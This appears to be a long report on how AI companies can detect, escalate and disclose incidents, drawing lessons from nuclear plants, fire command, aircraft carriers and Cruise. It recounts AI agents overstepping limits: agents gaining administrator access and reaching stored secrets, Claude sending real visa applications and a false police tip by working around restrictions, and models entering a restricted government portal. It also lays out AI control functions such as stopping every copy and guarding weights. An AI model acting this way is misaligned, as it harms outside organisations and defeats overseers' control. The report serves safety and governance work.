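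That evening, workers began pumping seawater into Unit 1. A TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office soon told Yoshida to stop because the prime minister hadn't approved it. People there were discussing whether seawater might restart the chain reaction. The question was reasonable because a restart would threaten the highest-ranked function, but seawater was no more likely to cause one than the fresh water workers had been pumping in since the morning. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to carry on, then loudly ordered him to stop so that head office would hear. He was right about the cooling, but a response that relies on a manager deceiving his superiors will fail when the manager is wrong.

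Severe accident guidelines exist for this stage, when the core is melting or soon will be. The priority moves from saving the fuel to preserving the containment and limiting the release. Decisions move from the control room to a technical team and a senior manager, who compare the benefits and harms of each step. Water cools the fuel, for instance, but can produce explosive hydrogen when it meets very hot metal. Fukushima had such guidelines, but they were written for control panels with power. When the power failed, staff wired car batteries to the gauges. Many plants have since bought portable generators and written instructions for taking essential readings without normal power.

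### What would an AI developer protect?

The federal guidance of October 2026 gives AI companies ten practices but doesn't rank what to protect first. The following list is an inference from the nuclear list and starts with the functions that are hardest to recover.

| Rank | Function | A reading that would count as red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can stop every running copy | An agent keeps working after a stop command |
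| 2 | The company controls every copy of the model's weights | Somebody or something sends weights to an unapproved machine |
| 3 | Agents can reach only approved systems | An agent's machine connects to an unapproved address |
| 4 | Agents have only the access that people gave them | An account or administrator right appears that nobody granted |

As in a reactor, each red would have a prepared response, such as cutting the network for every run that shares the affected service. OpenAI's staff saw a red for the third function in May, when agents reached the internet. A check of the fourth on June 27 would have found another, because the agents were already administrators of Artifactory. The responders wouldn't have needed to work out what the agents were trying to do. A list drawn up after the Hugging Face attack is bound to cover that attack, so a company should test its own list on other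 incidents.

The nuclear list has no entry for working instruments, and Fukushima suggests that this is a serious omission. The omission matters even more with AI, because an agent may be able to change the logs. Reliable records are hard to place in the ranking, because the team needs them to know the state of everything else. A simpler solution than ranking them is a rule that the team treats a function as red if they can't confirm its state within, say, 15 minutes.

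The analogy is weakest in assuming that a list of safety functions can be complete. Reactor designers derived their six functions from physics, and heat doesn't look for ways around a barrier, as an AI agent might. Nobody can show that four functions, or any larger number, cover everything an agent might do. When Anthropic's model sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, it may not have escaped from anything or gained any new access. All four functions could have stayed normal throughout, and somebody would still have had to notice that the form was real.

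## How does a warning reach someone who can stop the system?

Anyone who noticed that the State Department form was real would still have had to tell someone who could stop the test. Warnings can easily get lost at this stage. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in May 2026, yet in July the leaders handling the compromised server didn't know the board existed.

Emergency services have a widely used way of organising people during an emergency, but experts agree much less about how to get a warning to the right person beforehand.

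### One commander

American firefighters set up the incident command system in 1968 to manage wildfires, according to Google's *Incident Response*. A big fire draws crews from several agencies, so the system gives them a shared vocabulary and a single chain of command. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) now teaches it for all kinds of emergencies.

The incident commander sets the objectives, and each other person reports to only one supervisor, which prevents conflicting orders. In *NIMS Management Characteristics*, FEMA suggests about five subordinates per supervisor as a guideline. A supervisor with too many people appoints others to manage some of them. If the commander and each supervisor manage five people, the commander can direct 30 people through one layer of supervisors and 155 through two.

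The CDC, the US public health agency, lists separate sections under the commander for operations, planning, logistics and finance. Operations deals with the fire as it is now, while planning works out what it may do next, because the people fighting it have little attention to spare for that.

A commander who hands over command must brief the successor and tell everyone about the change. If several authorities are involved, they can form a unified command and set objectives jointly.

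People other than the commander can also call a halt. Under FEMA's *Safety Officer* (2021), the officer who watches for hazards to the responders can stop unsafe actions at any time. US rules for hazardous materials go further and let the safety official override the commander and suspend the operation if people are in imminent danger, according to the trade magazine ISHN.

### What software companies changed

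Google adapted this system for computer failures. Google's *Managing Incidents* tells an invented story in which an engineer named Malcolm tries to fix some struggling servers without consulting anyone in charge and brings them all down. Google's remedy is to let only the operations team change the computer system during an incident. One person handles communication and another handles planning. The commander keeps a shared document up to date so that people can follow events without interrupting.

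A fire service usually knows who its commanders are, but at Google the person who declares an incident typically becomes the commander and keeps every role they haven't delegated. This starts a response quickly but can put an inexperienced person in charge. In one outage, an engineer declared an incident 25 minutes after the first alert, but her colleagues investigated separately for about two hours. She then handed command to someone more experienced, who assigned roles and divided the work. The outage lasted six hours and 40 minutes.

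In another case, nobody declared an incident. In May 2017, a developer noticed that a new version of the software for Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker, was fetching certain files 48 times a day instead of once. He stopped the release when it had reached a quarter of users. Colleagues wrongly blamed a known bug, arranged more server capacity and resumed the release. When it reached everyone on June 3, half of users' requests failed over the weekend. As with OpenAI's restart on July 7, 2026, the first person to see the problem was able to stop the system, but the team resumed before it understood the cause.

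Google reports that teams resolve incidents faster when they manage them formally, but it gives no figures. A fair comparison would be difficult because teams probably use formal management for the more serious problems.

Its criteria for declaring an incident are whether a second team has to help, whether customers can see the outage, and whether the problem remains unsolved after an hour's concentrated work. These suit outages better than control incidents. An agent can gain administrator access without affecting customers, and responders may trace this to a test within minutes. An AI company therefore also needs a criterion for when an agent exceeds its limits, whether or not anything has stopped working.

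Microsoft, in its advice on responding to AI incidents, argues that escalating unnecessarily does little harm, while escalating late can do a great deal. By the earlier formula for action thresholds, if a needless call wastes $1,000 of people's time and a timely one averts $1 million of harm, calling is worthwhile once the probability of that harm exceeds about 0.1%. The threshold for stopping the run in the earlier example was 1%, so people should report a worry well before they would be willing to stop anything.

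### Life on an aircraft carrier

Incident command starts once someone declares an incident. Research on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than expected, also covers how people notice and report trouble before then.

Much of this research began in the 1980s, when Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that included US aircraft carriers. They found the hierarchy on the carriers less rigid than they had expected. *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how officers planned the next day's flying by arguing and negotiating, and turned to a superior only when they couldn't agree.

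On the flight deck, even the most junior sailor had a duty to halt operations without asking permission if they saw danger. Superiors might review the decision later, but they didn't punish sailors for being wrong and often publicly congratulated those who were right.

The crew also checked one another constantly. Before each landing, sailors had to set four machines to match the aircraft's weight and speed, so that the cables on the deck would stop it safely. Up to a dozen people listened for anything unusual as others read out the settings. By April 1987, the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, and the researchers found no recorded case in which a wrong setting had caused the loss of an aircraft.

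But Rochlin and colleagues also describe a "can-do" organisation that hated to admit it wasn't ready. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's preparation to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, which visibly raised the risk. Apparently nobody aboard could hold up the schedule, even though a sailor could stop a landing. An AI company could have the same problem if an engineer can pause a run but nobody feels able to delay a release.

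Karl Weick, who wrote about the Mann Gulch fire, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised what such organisations do in their book *Managing the Unexpected*. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, list their five principles:

- **Preoccupation with failure.** People treat near-misses as warnings and don't take a quiet year as proof of safety.
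- **Reluctance to simplify.** They distrust easy explanations of a problem.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** They watch closely for threats in the work as it is actually being done.
- **Commitment to resilience.** They keep correcting errors and limiting the damage.
- **Deference to expertise.** They listen to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank.

Deference to expertise matters most for a warning. At OpenAI in June 2026, it would have meant asking someone who understood agent behavior whether a shared message board was worrying, even if that person was junior and had no role in incident response.

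### The case against high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought good habits could not prevent every accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, with tight coupling, where trouble spreads before people can intervene. Complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, but tight coupling requires them to follow central orders exactly, and Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both.

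Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two views on the American nuclear arsenal and largely sided with Perrow. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off, and somebody had to drive onto the runway to stop them. The system for spreading warnings had created the danger. Sagan also found that people often hid or played down near-misses to avoid blame, which made it harder to learn from them.

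Another sociologist, Diane Vaughan, studied the years before the Challenger disaster and described a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find something that the design doesn't allow, such as damage to a seal. They investigate, decide that the risk is acceptable and fly again. The shuttle returns safely, so they come to see that level of damage as normal and judge later damage against it. Nobody has to break a rule or ignore a warning. The people with the most expertise make each decision, so deferring to them won't necessarily help.

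An AI company could drift in the same way. If agents regularly probe the network during hacking tests and nothing bad follows, staff may start to see probing as normal, and later unauthorised accounts as well. To guard against this, the company can compare each event with the limit it originally set rather than with last month's events, and have someone outside the team approve every exception.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticise both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. They think Perrow was right about complexity but wrong to judge whole industries by it, since engineers can design the same kind of plant in different ways. His classification also predicts accidents poorly. It puts aircraft among the riskiest systems and manufacturing among the safest, although airliners rarely crash and some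 refineries and chemical plants have many accidents.

They mainly criticize both sides for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but reliable parts can still cause an accident together. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander because its legs produced a normal burst of false signals as they unfolded. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its engineers had been told it should, and shut off the engines too early. OpenAI's agents were also reliable in one sense, because they persisted as the company had trained them to.

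Leveson and colleagues also doubt that other organisations can copy an aircraft carrier. The researchers who studied carriers visited in peacetime, when a carrier could postpone flights with little consequence, and the technology had changed slowly over decades. An AI company has to compete, and its technology changes every few months. Finding habits shared by organisations with good records also doesn't show that the habits caused the records. Roberts herself notes in *Organizing for Reliability* that the original research covered units that weren't necessarily typical of their organisations.

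The criticism most useful to AI companies is that the junior sailor can call off a landing but can't order one. Calling off a landing is nearly always safe because the sky around a carrier is fairly empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may come close to another aircraft taking off, and can't judge that risk from the cockpit. So junior staff can safely have the power to stop a system only if stopping leads to a safe state, and designers have to make sure that it does.

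### Does adopting the principles prevent accidents?

Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites US Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Better ships and aircraft must account for some of that improvement, so the figures don't measure how much the crews' habits contributed.

Hospitals offer better evidence because many have adopted the principles deliberately. Morales and colleagues found 11 studies published between 2016 and 2025, but didn't grade their quality. The results for serious harm are mixed:

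| Hospitals studied | Comparison | Result for serious events |
|---|---|---|
| 32 US children's hospitals | Before and after | Fell from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days |
| 1 veterans' hospital | Before and after | No significant change, though potentially serious events fell by more than half |
| 25 US children's hospitals | More and less advanced adopters | No significant link with overall progress, but fewer where the safety culture was stronger |
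| 18 veterans' facilities | 121 others | No significant difference |

The last study has the strongest design because it compared 18 facilities with others, whereas the 32 children's hospitals might have improved anyway. Staff at those 18 facilities reported more safety events, and less serious types of harm rose slightly there while falling elsewhere. Morales and colleagues think this is probably because staff became better at noticing and reporting harm. That is plausible, but it means a rising count could indicate either success or failure. Serious events are also so rare that a study could miss a real benefit.

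The principles therefore seem to get more warnings reported, but the evidence that they prevent disasters is weak. An AI company that adopts them should expect the number of reported incidents to rise. It shouldn't judge managers by that number, because doing so would give them a reason to discourage reports.

### Deciding which AI incidents to pass on

More reports are useful only if somebody can tell which ones matter. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, April 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which incidents need international attention and tests them on ten cases. A company could use much of the same logic internally.

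| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? |
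| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to cooperate? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near-miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems share? |

The assessor works through the questions and ends with one of three results: escalate, alert (share information or offer help) or discard. If the answer to the third question is yes, the assessor escalates at once, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

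Gomez and colleagues escalated five cases: a state-backed spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, two cases involving Russian influence operations, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, and psychological harm among chatbot users. They gave two other cases an alert: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work.

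The researchers discarded the last three cases. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the first, an alleged ricin plot, and the second, a case of military targeting, was outside the scope question. In the third, OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, but the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities. Discarding this case was consistent with the researchers' criteria because AI hadn't caused the shooting, but the warning didn't reach anyone who could act on it. A company's own criteria should also cover incidents that its systems detect but don't cause.

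The criteria worked best on sudden, serious events with a clear link to AI. They were harder to apply to harm that builds up. Users made about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at the peak, and an assessor would probably not have escalated any one image. The fourth question allowed the researchers to treat the images as one incident. Even then, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the "severe" level in any category of the scale they used, so escalating them took some judgement.

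Gomez and colleagues found four weaknesses in existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and suggest repairs based on other fields:

- **Waiting for harm.** Many rules apply only once somebody has been hurt. The World Health Organization requires countries to report even one case of smallpox, and AI rules could treat leaked model weights similarly.
- **Judging incidents one at a time.** EU financial rules make firms combine related computer failures that share a cause.
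- **Thresholds that are vague or too high.** A developer can't easily measure "serious harm" to health, while SB 53 sets its bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Several moderate thresholds would leave fewer gaps.
- **Looking only for separate events.** Some harms never start or stop. Banks expect a certain amount of fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance, and AI companies could do the same with signs of distress among users.

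The last repair needs agreed categories and continuous data, and AI companies currently have neither in a form that outsiders can compare.

Ten cases are too few to show how reliable the criteria are, and other assessors might have reached different results. The researchers also chose mostly notable cases, so the exercise provides little evidence of how often the criteria would raise a false alarm in ordinary use.

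Combining related incidents would probably have helped OpenAI most. The sighting in May, the alert on June 27 and the takeover that staff found on July 5 all involved agents misusing Artifactory. If staff had filed all three under "Artifactory", the people planning the July restart would have seen the message board in the earlier entries. But this works only if the first team reports something that looks minor.

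### OpenAI's new rules

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to centralise its response. It is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing safety plan, so that alignment, safety and security staff no longer have to work out which of them should handle an incident. The procedure will list behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also define who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. OpenAI didn't name those people in its August report.

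OpenAI wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue and sets a deadline that should prevent decision inertia. It might have made a large difference on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and the agents reached OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43. Even if notification and investigation had each taken the full 30 minutes, a pause would have come at 13:03. But responders can pause the right activity only if they know which one caused the alert.

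The rule might not have changed the decision on June 27, because the rule depends on what counts as a false alarm. Someone could call the port sweep a false alarm because a hacking test explained it, or a real one because the agents were moving through the network. The list of behaviours that require escalation should settle such cases, provided that staff can't dismiss a listed behaviour just because they know which test it came from.

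OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee also review these reforms. The group, made up of the company's safety leaders, makes recommendations to management, and the committee oversees safety and security. Neither replaces an on-call person who can answer a page at any hour.

### Who should be able to stop a run?

The carrier example suggests giving many people the power to pause a test and very few the power to restart it. A paused test can usually continue the next day, so a junior engineer doesn't need to understand the whole company to pause one safely. A live product is more like the busy airport, because customers may depend on it in ways the engineer can't see. For a live product, it makes more sense to let on-call staff cut off a single agent or feature and leave a full shutdown to the incident commander.

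Letting many people pause tests will lead to mistakes. Suppose 200 employees can pause a test, and each has a 1% chance of doing so needlessly in a given month. That makes an average of two needless pauses a month, which would cost $0.4 million at the earlier figure of $0.2 million each. Averting one $20 million emergency would pay for more than four years of these pauses.

The decision to restart a system needs more protection from commercial pressure. Leveson and colleagues report that before the Columbia accident, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the space station, while managers still said safety was the priority. At OpenAI, executives reportedly responded to a warning about poor monitoring by pointing to the release schedule. The person who approves a restart therefore shouldn't also be responsible for meeting the release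 date.

Someone with no stake in the release could be too cautious, since they would lose nothing by delaying it. The chief executive could settle disputes, as long as overruling a refusal requires giving the board's safety committee a written reason. Bad decisions would then be harder to make casually, though still possible.

Staff who are authorized to stop a run may still not do it, just as pilots sometimes continue unstable approaches when they could abort the landing. A company can check for this by running unannounced drills and counting how often people stop a run. If there have been hundreds of serious alerts and no needless pauses, staff are probably waiting until they are certain. Managers can counter this by publicly thanking the next person who stops a run over a false alarm.

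## What should outsiders be told before the facts are settled?

After stopping a run, a company still has to decide what to tell people outside it, and when. If it speaks too early, it may say something false or alarm people who were never at risk. If it waits until it is sure, the people affected can't protect themselves in the meantime and may hear the news from somebody else.

The harm these errors do depends on who is told. A mistaken private warning may waste a few hours of the recipient's time, while newspapers may repeat a mistaken public statement for weeks. A company should therefore need much less evidence to warn an affected organisation than to announce a cause. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before it knew who was responsible, and its users could act on the disclosure.

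### Three clocks in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send tips about unsolved killings. Its task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank.

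Hoefer points out that a case like this has at least three dates to track. The false tip arrived on July 18. Anthropic detected it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. This criticism combines a delay in detection and a delay in reporting, which need different remedies. A legal deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the reporting delay. If Anthropic had told the police within 24 hours of finding the tip, they would still have heard more than ten weeks after it arrived.

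The nine-day delay is also hard to defend. Anthropic told the police on October 7 and the State Department on October 8, then published its report on October 9, which suggests that it prepared all the notices together. The police department's safeguards had flagged the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it. But the police learned this only after Anthropic contacted them, and until then Anthropic could not have known whether anyone was following a false lead.

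Anthropic said the newly disclosed incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity cases. It attributed most of them to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That explanation fits the visa applications, which the model sent through the real form because the practice copy wouldn't load, but it fits the false tip less well. Anthropic had asked the model to carry out invented tasks on real websites, so the test's design seems at least as much to blame.

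News of the visa case took even longer to reach the people affected. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. The State Department heard about the first one about five months after it was submitted.

Anthropic's public report didn't name the agencies because some of them had asked not to be named, though the Philadelphia police identified themselves the same day. A company can reasonably let affected organisations choose whether it names them, but it shouldn't expect the names to stay private.

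The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also turned off internet access for Claude during all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. IANS reports that Anthropic restricted only some types of access. Either way, outsiders learned more from the decision than they would have from a reassurance, because it implied that Anthropic didn't yet trust its monitoring.

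### Waiting for the investigation to finish

OpenAI made the second kind of error more plainly. One of its research models entered a restricted portal for Australian Medicare statistics on June 18, but OpenAI did not tell the responsible agency until September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI had known since August, as Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) notes, and it sent the news to a general email address.

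OpenAI later apologised. It admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its own investigation (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The delay didn't help OpenAI either. Its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, but by the time Australians heard this, their prime minister was already calling the incident "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

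Writing to a general email address is a separate mistake. The message may meet a legal requirement, but it doesn't warn anyone if nobody with authority reads it. Companies can avoid this by keeping a list of security contacts and phoning them before writing.

Google also waited to tell the public about an incident. Fischer and Presta recount that its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and that Google disclosed this nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment.

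### What Cruise told its regulators

The best-documented case of a company disclosing too little involves Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that operated driverless robotaxis. On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

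Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response. The firm's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, reconstructs the night:

| Approximate time | What Cruise knew or did |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The collision happened |
| 9:32 p.m. | The car sent a 14-second video that ended before the dragging |
| 2:15 a.m. | Cruise obtained a longer video that showed the dragging |
| 3:45 a.m. | An employee told colleagues in writing that the car had moved the pedestrian after hitting her |
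| 6 a.m. | Managers discussed the dragging at a crisis meeting |
| 10 to 11 a.m. | Staff met the federal road safety regulator, then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. Cruise planned to show officials the full video rather than describe what happened. But a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to the federal regulator left it out as well. Cruise also kept giving reporters its original account, in which the car braked hard after another driver caused the accident.

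Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but didn't find that Cruise set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for the investigation, so readers may discount the last finding a little. In 2024 the company admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report.

The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, partly over what Cruise had disclosed and partly because it considered the cars unsafe. The chief executive resigned in November, and Cruise cut about 900 jobs in December. Its penalties in 2024 included $1.5 million to the federal regulator and $500,000 in the criminal case, which were small compared with the cost of losing the permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

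Cruise's first account was a fair summary of the short video. The company's error was to keep using it after 3:45 a.m., when staff knew it left out the worst part, the dragging. A company that makes an early statement has a duty to correct it, and someone has to be responsible for doing so. Some of the people at Cruise who knew about the dragging were also talking to reporters and regulators, but the company still didn't correct its account.

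### The deadlines

No broad US federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour to the public, according to *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). US states and the European Union have filled part of the gap.

| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
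| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In use, but voluntary |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Immediately | Announced without penalties |

The definitions matter more than the number of hours. All three state laws use essentially the same narrow definition of a reportable incident, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet it. A false police tip that harmed nobody would presumably be even further from meeting it.

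It is less clear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding.

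The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, deals best with incomplete facts. It has companies report on an incident more than once, so they have less reason to wait until they are certain. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final version within 60 days after that.

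The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, first demanded immediate disclosure on October 9. A week later, its leaders warned that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, and the reporting system for AI companies didn't exist yet. Their 120-day deadline to settle the government's approach falls in mid-February 2027.

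In November the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reports that on December 7 the administration told regulators to encourage companies to share such information.

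It isn't obvious who would benefit from the November proposal. Newsroom America describes it as relief for companies hit by AI-driven attacks. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report that relies on an anonymous official, describes it as a way to get AI developers to report security incidents. A developer whose agent broke into somebody else's system would want to know which account is right before relying on the proposal.

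### Candour and liability

A report that helps other companies prevent an incident can also help someone sue the company that wrote it. Hoefer notes that a candid account may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

Unsettled law makes this worse. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules, although experts doubt that existing law covers agents that act on their own. The main federal law against hacking, for example, requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without permission. A company's lawyers can't tell how much liability a frank statement might create, so they have good reason to cut it.

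GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near-misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends a trial of safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. The two proposals depend on each other because a near-miss usually leaves no victim to complain, so a regulator will seldom learn of one unless the company volunteers the information.

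Since 1976, for example, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally waive the penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

Legal protection for incident reports could let a careless company escape liability by filing one. One answer is to protect only the report itself, so that a plaintiff can't quote the company's analysis but can still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. This works only if the logs survive, and GovAI separately recommends specifying what data developers must keep. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, which would make the public less dependent on a company's willingness to criticise itself.

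A safe harbour should also require the company to warn affected outsiders promptly. Otherwise a company could admit a problem to a regulator and receive protection without telling the Philadelphia police. The task force has proposed only flexibility from regulators, which would not stop private lawsuits.

### Does admitting uncertainty damage trust?

Companies may also stay quiet because they expect "we don't know yet" to sound incompetent. Experiments suggest that this fear is exaggerated.

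*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people in all, including one on the BBC News website. People read a statistic, such as an unemployment figure, either alone or with a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw a numerical range recognised that the figure was less certain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, if at all. Vague verbal warnings that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more.

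In its first statement, the company should say "between 15 and 25 forms" rather than "about 20, though this may change", if it has grounds for the range.

In a 2022 trial, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed just over 300 people in Britain a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, worded with either certainty or uncertainty, and then told them all that the vaccine might be less effective than expected. People who had read the confident version lost more trust in the government than those who had read the uncertain one. This is probably the most useful result for a crisis team, because the team's first account is quite likely to need correcting.

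John Kerr and colleagues, also in 2022, compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that disclosed risks and uncertainties. Readers trusted the two vaccine messages equally, but they trusted the balanced message about nuclear power more than the persuasive one. The persuasive message still won more support for nuclear power, so a communications team that argues for a confident tone may be right about the short-term effect.

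The effect on trust also depends on the kind of uncertainty disclosed. A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that ranges and margins of error usually didn't harm trust and sometimes increased it, but that disagreement among experts often reduced it. A company whose engineers disagree about the cause may do better to list the explanations it is testing than to announce that they disagree.

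None of these experiments involved a company explaining its own failure. Readers have less reason to trust such a company than to trust a statistics office, and may suspect that "we are still investigating" is an excuse. An admission of uncertainty will probably be more believable if it comes with a date for the next update and facts that embarrass the company.

### The first statement

A sound first statement has four parts: what the company knows, what it doesn't know, what it is doing and when it will say more. The CDC's training in crisis communication teaches much the same content. Anthropic could have sent the Philadelphia police something like this soon after September 28:

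| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Known | "On July 18, one of our AI models submitted a false tip through your unsolved murders website. It has no knowledge of the case. The text and time are below so that you can find it." |
| Unknown | "We don't know whether anyone has acted on the tip. We are still checking whether our models sent you others." |
| Being done | "We have shut down the test that produced it and are searching our records." |
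| Next update | "We will call you by 5 p.m. tomorrow, even if we have nothing new. Until then, you can reach the person in charge at this number." |

The statement doesn't explain why the model did it, because the police don't need to know that to discard the tip. Leaving out the cause also avoids the mistake Anthropic made on July 30, when it disclosed its first three cybersecurity incidents. That post said that it reflected the company's current understanding and that Anthropic would update it. But the caveat applied equally to the whole post, so readers couldn't tell that the diagnosis was much less certain than the description of events. SecurityWeek reports that the count of three also proved too low.

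It is safer for a company to say which particular point is uncertain ("we have found three incidents in the 141,006 runs we searched, and we don't yet know why the models continued"). When a claim changes, the company should say what it said before and what it now believes, and send the correction to everyone who received the original. Cruise's regulators and the reporters it had briefed needed such a correction on the morning of October 3.

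## How would governments decide in a crisis no single company can contain?

Cruise could take its robotaxis off the road, and OpenAI could shut down its test. But if an AI system is running on computers its developer doesn't control, someone else has to stop it, and that will often be a government.

Officials may not be able to tell whether an attack comes from an escaped AI agent or a hostile state. The evidence will also be scattered, because the developer has the model's records while victims and cloud companies in several countries have the logs. Chatham House, a British policy institute, points out that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. The most powerful countermeasures, such as cutting off networks or electricity, harm the public whether or not they stop the system.

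### Who did it?

Starting in spring 2025, RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran the same exercise four times to see how officials might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of 11 to 14 people who spent two hours playing the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

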